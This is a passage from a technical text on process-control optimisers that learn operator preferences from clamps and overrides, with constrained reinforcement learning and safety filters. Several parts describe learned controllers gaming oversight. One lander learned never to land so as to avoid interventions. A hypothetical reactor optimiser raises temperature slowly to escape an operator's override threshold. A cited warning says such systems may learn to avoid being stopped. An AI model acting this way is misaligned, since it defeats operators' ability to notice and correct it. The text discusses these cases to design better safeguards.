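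Each wrongly clamped variable can remove one of the controller's degrees of freedom, meaning one adjustment it can make independently. A controller that can move five setpoints can hold up to five outcomes at their most profitable limits. If operators fix three of those setpoints, it can hold at most two.

Clamps can also make the optimiser's remaining moves look wrong. In a small example by Elnawawi and colleagues, the optimiser adjusts two variables, and adding a clamp on an outcome reverses the direction of one adjustment. In a real plant, this might mean cutting the feed or using more steam. An operator who sees no reason for the feed cut may clamp the feed too, which leaves the optimiser even less freedom.

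Operators can also drop a variable, which removes it from the controller's calculation, or switch the controller off. Boder notes that they tend to switch off a whole controller rather than isolate the part causing trouble, so large controllers are more likely to be switched off unnecessarily. When operators drop an outcome, the controller also stops enforcing that outcome's limits, so the software should not let them drop a variable that has a hard limit.

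Boder lists eleven reasons why operators switch controllers off. The controller may lack a limit that matters to them, or its model may no longer match the plant. Its tuning, its economic objective or its estimates of product quality may be wrong. Some operators never learned how it works, perhaps because they were on leave during the training. Only one reason is plainly a matter of taste. Some operators enjoy running the plant themselves, just as some drivers dislike cruise control.

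Engineers disagree about how much operators should be able to change. Most plants let operators move limits and drop non-critical variables. A few lock most of the limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential settings. Boder sees advantages in both. Locking prevents gradual clamping, and when operators switch the controller off, engineers have to deal with the cause. But locking prevents good operators from using their knowledge.

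Locking the limits also hides information from an optimiser that learns preferences. A clamp shows which variable bothered the operator and by how much, whereas switching the optimiser off shows only that something did. A reasonable compromise is to allow clamps but give each one a reason and a review date, on which the software prompts the operator to confirm that the clamp is still needed.

### What a clamp costs

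The optimisation itself can price each clamp. Suppose the optimiser minimises a cost J while keeping each variable gᵢ at or below a limit bᵢ. The solver also returns a Lagrange multiplier for each limit,

λᵢ = −∂J*/∂bᵢ,

where J* is the lowest achievable cost. This is the shadow price introduced earlier, the gain from moving the limit by one unit. If the plant is not pressing against a limit, the multiplier is zero and a clamp there currently costs nothing.

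A multiplier is exact only for very small changes. In the example reactor, suppose each extra degree earns $20 an hour and an operator clamps the temperature at 134 °C. The multiplier is then $20 an hour per degree. If a product-quality limit stops the reactor at 136 °C, removing the clamp earns $40 an hour, not the $120 calculated by applying the multiplier all the way back to 140 °C. To find the full cost of a clamp, the software has to solve the problem again without it and compare the two results.

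Vargan and colleagues tried both calculations on their refinery column, which has 58 limits. At one moment, the plant was pressing against eight of them. They excluded one that the plant had already exceeded. Four of the others were at their documented values, and operators had tightened the remaining three:

| Clamped variable | Documented limit | Operator's limit | Cost per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
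| 20 | 369 | 368 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 8 | 326 | 316 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| 1 | 195 | 191.5 | 93.2 | 326 |

The last column gives the total cost of each clamp, which is the cost per unit multiplied by the size of the clamp. Vargan and colleagues rank the clamps by cost per unit, which ranks variables 20 and 8 equally, although the clamp on variable 8 has ten times the total cost. The total is therefore the better figure to show an operator. These costs are in the units of the optimisation problem, not money, because the problem includes penalties for crossing soft limits.

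The quick method, which uses only the multipliers, gave nearly the same prices. The largest difference was for variable 1, where it gave 100 instead of 93.2. The analysis also showed how long each clamp lasted over 48 hours of data. An operator had restored the limit on variable 20 after 12 hours, while the other two clamps needed further investigation.

A clamp with a high shadow price is not necessarily wrong, since it may be protecting a damaged pump. Ranking clamps by shadow price is most useful for deciding which ones to ask operators about first.

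### Learning from interventions

Researchers have tested several ways to train a controller from human interventions, mostly on robots or in simulated driving, where a person can react within seconds and the system can repeat a failed attempt. In a chemical plant, the effects of a bad setpoint may take hours to appear. The results below are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well they would work in a control room.

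The simplest approach treats an intervention as a demonstration. Whenever a person takes over, the software records the state and the person's action, and trains the controller to do the same in similar states. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to slow down earlier. Similarly, an operator who applies full cooling to the reactor at 139 °C does not mean that it should normally run at full cooling.

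In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot in three tasks, recording about 200,000 steps in total. The participants tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained controller and human demonstrations of the task.

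Teegavarapu and colleagues used corrections only to suggest which actions to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for corrected actions but excludes it when estimating the value of earlier states, because otherwise the robot would learn to seek out situations that lead to interventions. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

RLIF uses only the timing of a person's interventions and ignores what the person did. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that leads to fewer interventions. Luo and colleagues tested it with simulated experts who were poor at the task. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference expert.

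| Simulated task | Intervening expert | Imitation | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | About 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

Scores were lower when the interventions were random, which shows that much of the useful information was in their timing. With a real person intervening, a robot arm took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a 100% success rate.

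RLIF's guarantee depends on a specific assumption about the person. The expert must be likely to intervene whenever the expert's own action is better than the controller's by more than a tolerance δ, as judged by some reference policy. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the expert's policy) + δε/(1 − γ).

ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from those two policies, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 100 × δε. If an operator tolerates a lot before stepping in, δ is large and the guarantee is weak.

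*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulation in which the supervisor stopped a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by keeping the lander away from the ground, so it never landed. A reactor optimiser can fail in the same way. If an operator overrides it only above 138 °C, it can avoid every override by keeping the reactor at 100 °C, where the reactor may make very little product.

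Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the controller's original policy, so that the controller changes only as much as it needs to. A controller trained this way learned to land, but the original policy has to contain some knowledge of the task. When it started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, RIFT barely improved on that policy's success rate of nearly 50%.

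An intervention can also be treated as a comparison between the human's action and the controller's. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the supervisor where the controller's current action is predicted to lead over the next ten steps, about one second of driving. If the supervisor intervenes, the software records the human action as better than the controller's, both in the current state and in the first few predicted states. Training then makes the human action more probable in all of these states and also teaches the controller to imitate the corrections.

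In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which the human drove 2,900. The best competing method reached 46%, with the human driving 4,900 steps. Extending the comparison to four predicted states worked best, because the correction fits later states less well.

In the reactor example, suppose the optimiser chooses u = 4 at 136 °C and the operator replaces it with u = 0. Without disturbances, the optimiser's choice would lead to 138, 140, 142 and 144 °C. The software would record that u = 0 is better than u = 4 at each of these temperatures. That is true, but at 144 °C the reactor needs strong cooling, which neither action provides.

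*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses the robot's behaviour before the intervention. The method assumes that the person found this behaviour steadily worse until they stepped in, and that they preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. The corrected paths were especially useful for working out where the person wanted the arm to go, and the earlier behaviour for predicting when the person would intervene. A model that combined both did well on each task, including for people whose data it had not been trained on. They did not use the learned preferences to control a robot.

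Treating an override as a comparison is probably the best of these options for an optimiser that learns an operator's preferences, because it assumes the least. It assumes only that the operator's action was better than what the optimiser was about to do, not that it was ideal. Overrides also help with a problem from the previous section, that a fair comparison needs two runs from the same state, because the software can simulate the plant under both actions from the moment of the override.

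### What one override can mean

All of these methods assume that the person intervened because the controller's behaviour was worse. Suppose the optimiser raises the example reactor's target from 130 °C to 134 °C, and operator A clamps the temperature at 131 °C. There are at least five possible explanations:

- **Taste.** A simply likes a cooler reactor.
- **A missing limit.** A seal on a downstream pump wears out quickly above 132 °C, and nobody has told the optimiser.
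- **A wrong model.** The heater has become stronger than the model assumes, so the temperature keeps overshooting.
- **A faulty sensor.** A has noticed that the thermometer reads 3 °C too low.
- **A misunderstanding.** A thinks that the reactor trips at 140 °C, when the trip is at 150 °C.

Operators sometimes reject advice only to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of an operator who ignores advice to replace a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction comes true.

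If the optimiser treats every override as a preference, it will learn from the faulty thermometer that A prefers 131 °C, and it may keep running the reactor too cool even after someone replaces the thermometer. Worse, the fault may stay hidden, because once the optimiser has adapted to it, operators no longer make the overrides that would lead engineers to investigate. Treating a preference as a fault usually takes up only some of an engineer's time, so it is better to send doubtful cases to an engineer.

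The following procedure puts this into practice. It is a suggestion rather than an industry standard.

1. **Carry out the override** if it stays within the hard limits, and record the measurements, the optimiser's prediction and both actions. Ask the operator for a short reason once the plant is calm.
2. **Check the sensors** against a second instrument or a heat balance. If they disagree, send the case to the instrument engineers.
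3. **Check the model** by comparing its recent predictions with what the plant did. If the errors are larger than usual, send the case to the control engineers.
4. **Look for a missing limit.** If the operator mentions equipment or an outcome that the optimiser does not cover, send the case to the process engineers. The clamp stays in place until they decide whether to add a limit.
5. **Look for a misunderstanding.** Show the operator which limits and costs led to the optimiser's choice. If the operator no longer objects, or was only testing the system, send the case to the engineers responsible for training and displays.
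6. **Confirm the preference.** Show simulated runs of both actions without labelling them. If both stay within the hard limits and the operator still prefers the override, add one comparison to the preference model.

Cases that remain unclear also go to the engineers. The sensor check comes before the model check because a bad measurement can make a good model look wrong.

The model is easy to check in the example reactor. At 130 °C with u = 2, the next temperature should be 131 °C, give or take the 1 °C disturbance. If the thermometer shows 133 °C, a difference in preferences can't explain it. Either the thermometer or the model, including its bound on disturbances, must be wrong.

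If operators A and B, who like different temperatures, both start clamping the same variable in the same week, the plant has more likely changed than their preferences. A hierarchical preference model would wrongly treat this as a change in the crew's average preference, which is another reason to check for faults first. The software should also count each clamp as a single comparison, however long it lasts. Otherwise a clamp forgotten for two weeks would outweigh everything else the operator has done.

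### When operators do not intervene

It is tempting to treat every action that an operator leaves alone as approved. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do use the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot's action was good enough, but their model also includes the effort of intervening. In simplified form, the probability of an intervention is

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value expected from the robot − c),

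where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort. If the person's action is better by 1 and intervening takes no effort, the probability is 84%. With c = 2, it falls to 16%. An operator who has to click through four screens to override the optimiser may therefore dislike its actions just as much as one with a button to hand, and override it far less often. The formula also uses the value that the person expects from the robot, so somebody who trusts it too much will let bad actions pass.

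Override logs are a biased sample of what operators dislike. Suppose an operator dislikes 100 of the optimiser's moves, 50 on quiet nights and 50 during busy periods. If the operator overrides 30% of the disliked moves when it is quiet and 4% when it is busy, the log will contain 15 overrides from quiet nights and two from busy periods. An optimiser fitted to these counts without correction will model the operator as much easier to please when busy.

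*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that people with different levels of expertise intervened at significantly different times, although the situation had a larger effect. In a control room, some operators may stop intervening because they no longer trust their own skills. An engineer interviewed by Control Global in 2012 said that operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move a variable once MPC does it for them.

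Training an optimiser to avoid overrides makes the bias worse. Suppose operator A, who likes 130 °C, overrides the optimiser whenever the temperature rises by more than 2 °C in an hour. An optimiser rewarded for avoiding overrides could raise the temperature by 1 °C an hour, from 130 °C to 137 °C over seven hours, without triggering an override. A would still prefer 130 °C, but would have had less reason to notice the change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that a system rewarded for finishing its task may learn to avoid being stopped. The design of the override controls also has to address this problem.

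A falling number of overrides can therefore mean that the optimiser has improved, that operators have given up on correcting it, or that its actions have become harder to question. Locking the limits also lowers the number, because operators can no longer clamp them.

A similar measurement problem occurs in robotics. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026), human intervention fell to 0.77% while robots succeeded in about 90% of attempts. But automated helpers also sometimes took over from the learned policy, so the low figure alone was not enough to judge that policy. Lin and colleagues therefore reserved periods for running the policy without the helpers and measured its progress directly.

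A plant should not stop operators from intervening for the sake of such a test. Instead, the software can pick random periods without overrides, including busy ones, and later ask the operator to compare what the optimiser did with a simulated alternative. The answers show whether operators were satisfied when they did nothing. Engineers can still use the number of overrides as a warning sign, but it should not be part of the optimiser's reward.

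## Constrained reinforcement learning and what its guarantees cover

In Gerold and colleagues' bioreactor, enough extra penicillin could outweigh a breach of the biomass limit, because both counted towards a single learned reward. Constrained reinforcement learning counts one or more costs separately from the reward, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward while keeping each cost below a set threshold.

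### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and thresholds:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] over all policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_i,t] ≤ d_i for every cost i.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_i,t is the cost of type i at that step, and d_i is its threshold, or budget. E is the average over all possible runs, and γ discounts later steps, as in RLIF. In the example reactor, the cost could be 1 whenever the temperature is above 140 °C and 0 otherwise. The operator's preferences affect only the reward, and the limits affect only the costs.

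Discounting makes sense for money but not for safety. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps from now counts only 0.37 times as much as one now. The example below therefore leaves γ out and sets a budget for the fraction of steps above the limit.

### One update of the policy and the multiplier

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget into a price. With J_R for the total reward of a policy π and J_C for its total cost, the Lagrangian is

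L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an adversary picks the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the adversary can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the adversary's best choice makes the second term zero, leaving only the reward. The policy that does best against this adversary is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within budget.

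Software solves the problem in alternating steps. For a fixed λ, it improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. It then raises λ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under:

λ(new) = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". It is the same quantity as the shadow price of a clamp, except that here it prices a violation budget instead of a degree of temperature.

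Suppose the comparisons with operator B never set an upper bound on the preferred temperature, and the learned reward wrongly peaks at 141 °C. With the brisk policy, the temperature is the target θ plus a disturbance, spread evenly between −1 and 1 °C. The average reward is −(θ − 141)², apart from a constant, and for targets between 139 and 141 °C the fraction of steps above 140 °C is (θ − 139)/2. To keep the numbers simple, the budget is 10% of steps, far more than a real plant should accept. Training starts with θ = 140 and λ = 2, and one update runs as follows:

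1. **Improve the policy.** The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is 2(141 − θ) − λ/2 = 2 − 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the target moves up to 140.1 °C.
2. **Measure the cost.** The reactor is now above 140 °C in 55% of steps.
3. **Update the multiplier.** With η = 2, λ becomes 2 + 2 × (0.55 − 0.10) = 2.9.

The target has moved in the wrong direction because the penalty for violations was still too small. As λ keeps rising, the target turns back, but the reactor stays over budget until the twelfth update. By then λ has overshot, reaching 8.5, and the target dips to 139.03 °C before they settle at θ = 139.2 °C and λ = 7.2.

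This oscillation is the method's main practical weakness. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) sets the multiplier with a PID controller, so that it also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them, though only in simulation so far. Other work, such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns a separate multiplier for each state, because a single multiplier for the whole run applies equally to dangerous and harmless states.

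### A simulated nuclear plant

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) applied a Lagrangian method to a simulated 320 MW nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. The controller chose the plant's power output to follow changing demand. It had to keep two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit within time-varying limits, which protect components from the wear of repeated heating and cooling. Ordinary PID controllers carried out its commands, partly so that people could still override them.

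The multipliers started at zero and could only rise, which prevents oscillation but also means that a price that has risen too high never comes down. Sun and colleagues compared this controller with others that used a fixed multiplier throughout training:

| Multiplier | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
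| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

Learning the multiplier removed the need to search for a good value, but a well-chosen fixed multiplier did almost as well. None of the controllers avoided violations completely, and a violation rate of 0.15% would put a plant outside its limits for about 13 hours a year.

Those results come from a simplified model, because the full simulator takes days to compute a single manoeuvre. When Sun and colleagues moved a controller trained this way to the full simulator, it followed demand well until a temperature approached its limit, where the guarantee mattered most. The controller's commands then began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant, even though the researchers had capped how much each command could change. They suspect that the simplified model, trained only on smooth changes in demand, had not captured how sharply reactor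 power responds to abrupt commands.

### Fixed penalties and Constrained Policy Optimization

A penalty method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, as the controllers with fixed multipliers did. This is simple, but the right amount depends on the task. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest multiplier that let the controller keep more than 75% of its unpenalised reward ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated tasks.

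At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that raises the predicted reward most while keeping the predicted cost within budget. A cap on the size of the change keeps these estimates reasonably accurate. If the policy is already over budget, CPO reduces the cost first. CPO gives more control over violations during training than waiting for a multiplier to rise, but each update takes more computation. Errors in the estimates can also still push the policy over budget.

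### Why a budget is not a hard limit

All of these methods apply the constraint to an average. Suppose engineers allow 0.1 hours of violation a day. A policy that stays within the limit for nine days and exceeds it for a full hour on the tenth meets this budget exactly, yet spends 36.5 hours a year above the limit. If the cost is 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise, an hour at 141 °C counts the same as an hour at 149 °C, just below the trip.

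Bloor and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to conflate when they call a controller "safe". The first is whether the constraint holds on average (statistical safety) or at every step (hard safety). The second is whether it applies during training, while the controller is still exploring, or only after deployment.

| | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Violations stay within budget on average while the controller explores | The finished policy stays within budget on average |
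| Hard | No exploratory action leads across a limit | No action of the finished policy leads across a limit |

Process plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, whereas standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly offers statistical safety for the finished policy. The example reactor was over budget for its first eleven updates, which is harmless in a simulator. But an optimiser that keeps adapting to its operators on the real plant never finishes training, so it needs hard safety for as long as it runs.

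In principle, a budget of zero would give a hard limit, because costs cannot be negative and so can average zero only if violations never happen. In the example, the target would then settle at 139 °C, the value the earlier formula 140 − 1/k gives for the brisk policy. But that formula follows from a known bound on the disturbance, whereas a learning algorithm estimates the cost from a limited number of runs, which may miss rare violations.

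### Chance constraints and backoffs

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of the average cost. The strictest common form is the joint chance constraint,

P(every limit holds at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − α,

where α might be 0.01. A run with even one violation counts as a failure.

A cost budget can be used to enforce a chance constraint. If a policy has on average at most 0.01 violating steps per run, no more than 1% of runs can contain a violation, since each of those runs contributes at least one step. Sun and colleagues used this argument to turn a chance constraint into a cost budget. The result is cautious, because a run with 50 violating steps uses as much of the budget as 50 runs with one each. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) similarly splits a joint constraint into individual ones. With two limits and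 a total allowance of 1%, for example, each limit could get 0.5%.

To achieve the required probability, engineers can train the controller against a tighter limit. If the original constraint is g ≤ 0, where g = T − 140 for the example reactor, the tightened one is

g + b ≤ 0.

Here b is the backoff. A backoff that is too small allows violations, and one that is too large wastes production or leaves no workable policy.

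Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, let software choose the backoffs:

1. **Train without backoffs**, using a penalty for violations.
2. **Simulate the policy** 1,000 times to see how widely each constrained variable spreads around its average, and set the initial backoffs accordingly.
3. **Rescale the backoffs and retrain.** Simulate the new policy 1,000 times and count the runs without a violation.
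4. **Calculate a lower bound** on the true probability of a run without a violation. If all 1,000 runs succeed, for instance, the true probability is at least 99.5%, at 99% confidence.
5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4** until the lower bound is as close as possible to the required probability. In the tests, this took at most 13 rounds.

If the software tries 13 sets of backoffs and keeps one that passes, that set may have passed partly by luck. Testing the final policy on a fresh batch of simulations would restore the stated confidence.

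Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, combined backoffs with foresight. They compare the problem to a car accelerating towards a wall. By the time the car is close to the wall, it may be going too fast to stop, so checking only the next step isn't enough. Their controller therefore learns two kinds of function from simulations. A Q-function estimates the total future reward after taking action u in state x. For each limit, an "oracle" G estimates the worst violation at any later point in the run. At each step, the controller solves

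maximise Q(x, u) over u, subject to G_j(x, u) + b_j ≤ 0 for every limit j.

Google and Trane used predictions of this kind on real cooling systems.

Both groups simulated a process in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulated it once with known equations and once with a model learned from only eight simulated batches. Pan and colleagues also simulated a four-hour reactor batch with limits of 420 K on temperature and 800 litres on volume.

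| Test | Required share of runs without a violation | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis, pigment, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | −2% |
| Petsagkourakis, pigment, learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | −11% |
| Pan, pigment | 99% | 18% | 99% | −2% |
| Pan, reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | −22% |

Backoffs met the requirement in every test. They reduced performance slightly where the process had a wide margin within its limits, and substantially in the reactor. Pan and colleagues report that their controller violated limits much less often than MPC, which violated them in 53% of pigment runs and 66% of reactor runs. But the MPC program used the average values of uncertain parameters and had no backoffs, so the comparison supports backoffs more than reinforcement learning.

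The reactor result also shows that meeting a chance constraint is not the same as enforcing a hard limit. Pan and colleagues describe the temperature limit as a safety requirement, yet about 9% of batches exceeded it. At that rate, a plant running one batch a day would exceed the limit about 33 times a year.

### What 99% means over a year

A 99% probability of staying within a limit means little unless the period it covers is stated. If a controller has that probability in each hour, it will cross the limit in an average of 87.6 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the hours are independent, the chance of a whole year without a violation is 0.99⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. If the 99% instead applies to each ten-day pigment batch, and batches are also independent, the chance of a year of continuous production without a violation is about 69%.

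For a 99% chance of a year without a violation, the chance of a violation in any given hour can be at most about one in 870,000. Confirming that rate by simulation, at 95% confidence, takes about 2.6 million simulated hours, or 300 years, without a violation. A fast simulator can run that many hours, but at such low rates the simulator's errors matter more than the number of runs. If the simulator leaves out a pump failure that happens once in 20 years, more runs will not reveal it.

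Chance constraints suit quality and wear, where a plant can tolerate an occasional violation. They can also reduce how often a controller approaches a hard limit, but a separate safeguard, such as a run-time filter that checks each action, has to block the remaining violations.

### When preferences change after training

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) defines operator preferences and safety limits separately, but training combines them into one objective, using a multiplier to weight the limits. The resulting policy depends on a particular reward and multiplier, and if the reward changes, the multiplier no longer weights the limits correctly.

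In the worked example, the multiplier λ settled at 7.2. If the learned reward doubles to −2(θ − 141)² and the software updates the policy but not λ, the best target becomes 141 − 7.2/8 = 140.1 °C. The reactor would then exceed its limit in 55% of steps instead of 10%. Returning to 10% would require doubling λ to 14.4.

This can happen even if the operator's preferences stay the same. The size of the learned utilities reflects how consistently the operator answers, so an operator who becomes more consistent could double the learned reward while still preferring the same runs. Fixing the scale of the reward before training prevents this failure, but not failures caused by a real change in priorities.

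*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated car to show how a penalty that suits one situation can fail in another. Driving rules, such as keeping away from other cars, were expressed either as a penalty or as a constraint. When the task changed from keeping a steady speed to pulling over, the old penalty was too strong and the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive between them. The constraint worked in both cases without tuning. However, the software chose a new controller for each situation, so the constraint carried over but the trained policy did not.

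The most direct response to a change in preferences is to retrain the policy and the multiplier together. Starting from the old policy saves time, but the software has to repeat all the safety tests before the new policy is used. Retraining is reasonable for a lasting change, such as a new product, but too slow for a shift change.

A policy can also take the preferences as an input. Bloor and colleagues describe goal-conditioned policies, π(u | x, g), which choose an action u from the state x and a goal g, such as a setpoint. Training covers many goals, so one policy can serve them all. Replacing g with an operator's preference weights gives a preference-conditioned policy, which adapts as soon as the weights change. Limits can be inputs too. Sun and colleagues trained a controller that received the current temperature limits and followed them as they changed, which suggests a way to include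 an operator's own tighter bounds.

The guarantee is weaker if the budget applies to the average over all preferences. Suppose ten operators work equal hours and the policy never violates a limit for nine of them. It can then violate the limit for one hour a day with the tenth and still average 0.1 hours a day across all ten. Each set of weights therefore needs its own budget and multiplier. Weights can vary continuously, so nobody can test them all, and operators should only be able to select weights within a range that engineers have tested closely.

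The multiplier can also be adjusted during operation. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* updates it from one episode to the next, for a range of budgets. On average, the multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in most tasks and around the tenth in one. That is fast, but a multiplier that responds to violations can rise only after they have happened.

Multi-objective methods such as *MORL4PC* instead prepare a set of policies for different weightings of the goals. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) trains such a set for rerouting power through a grid. Its three goals are to keep lines from overloading, stay close to the standard grid layout and switch equipment rarely. The software starts with weights that favour a single goal, then repeatedly picks the weights for which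 a new policy could improve most on those it already has. It can start training each new policy from the existing one with the most similar weights.

When an adversary disconnected power lines, the resulting policies were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure than a policy trained on line loading alone. But the test grid had only five nodes, and the final test had only two scenarios, each a week long. Lautenbacher and colleagues also choose which policy to recommend by how long it keeps the grid running, not by how well it matches an operator's preferences.

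Such a set of policies is probably the best choice for a plant with a small crew, because engineers can test every one. A preference-conditioned policy offers finer adjustment but is harder to test.

### Limits inferred from preferences

In the methods described so far, engineers set the limits and operators' answers shape only the reward. Some researchers also infer the limits from people's answers, because requirements such as "do not drive uncomfortably close" are hard to write as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) presents one such method, PbCRL. People compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe. The software learns a cost for each step, so that the total is below zero for safe runs and above zero for unsafe ones. A Lagrangian method then trains a policy whose average learned cost is at most zero.

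The standard Bradley-Terry model can fail here even if it ranks and labels every run correctly. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of −1 and the tenth, in which one collision led to several more, has a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, so the policy is over its limit. A model that gives the tenth run a cost of 2 still ranks it last and labels it unsafe, but the average falls to −0.7, so the policy appears safe.

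PbCRL corrects for this with a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a positive value δ instead of just above zero. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe run gets a higher learned cost than it would without the dead zone. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a locally optimal policy for the learned constraint. Neither proof shows that the learned constraint matches the true one.

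In simulated robot navigation, it came fairly close. The table shows the average true cost over five training runs.

| Task | Limit | Trained with the true cost | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

PbCRL also stayed within the limit on average in three walking and running tasks and two driving tasks. However, the result on the Push task varied by about 3 between training runs, so some of the five runs probably exceeded the limit of 35. Even the controllers trained with the true cost were slightly over their limits on two of the three tasks. On the tasks where Li and colleagues varied the size of the dead zone, δ, a value of 1 worked best. Smaller values led to underestimates of the risk, and a value of 2 made the policy too cautious. The method also assumes that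 people's answers contain no errors, which is unrealistic for operators.

Lindner and colleagues prove a stronger result for the simpler problem of picking the best option from a fixed list, such as a set of ready-made controllers. The reward of each option is known. Whether people find an option acceptable depends on a weighted sum of its features, but the weights are unknown. Each query gives a noisy measurement of that sum for one option. The algorithm, ACOL, queries only options that might be acceptable and have a higher reward than the best option already known to be acceptable. It stops when no such options remain.

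With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of error, ACOL returns the best acceptable option. In the worst case, and apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries it needs is proportional to

d / C²,

where d is the number of features and C is the distance between the limit and the option closest to it. Halving that distance quadruples the number of queries. In the driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 queries with δ = 0.05. At one a minute, an operator would need more than 200 eight-hour shifts to answer them. A variant with narrower confidence intervals needed about 1,000 and still found the right answer in the tests, but without the guarantee. Both versions may also try unacceptable options while they learn, which is fine for a simulated car but not for a running reactor.

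Better algorithms may reduce these numbers, but they can't supply information that operators don't have. A vessel's design pressure depends on its steel and welds, and an operator who has never seen a runaway reaction can't say at which temperature one would begin. Operators can learn little about 151 °C from years of uneventful runs at 139 °C. An inferred limit also depends on who answered, so it could change when a new shift starts, even though the reactor's trip stays at 150 °C.

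Inferred limits can still reveal constraints that engineers have missed, such as the pump seal that wears out above 132 °C. The optimiser can treat such a limit like a bound set by an operator, which may tighten the engineered limit but never relax it. It can also flag the limit for process engineers to explain.

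## Checking every action against the limits before it is carried out

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps violations within a budget on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. A safety filter instead checks each action the controller proposes before it reaches the plant, and removes or corrects any that could take the plant past a hard limit. Enforcing the limits then no longer depends on what the controller has learned.

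### Why no learned preference can cause a violation

Let S be a set of plant states that all lie within the hard limits. For each state x in S, let A(x) be the set of actions that keep the plant in S at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs within its assumed bound. Suppose that A(x) contains at least one action for every x in S. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The plant starts in S.
2. Whenever the plant is in S, the preference model ranks the actions in A(x), and the optimiser carries out the one ranked highest.
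3. Every action in A(x) leads to a state in S, so the plant is still in S at the next step.
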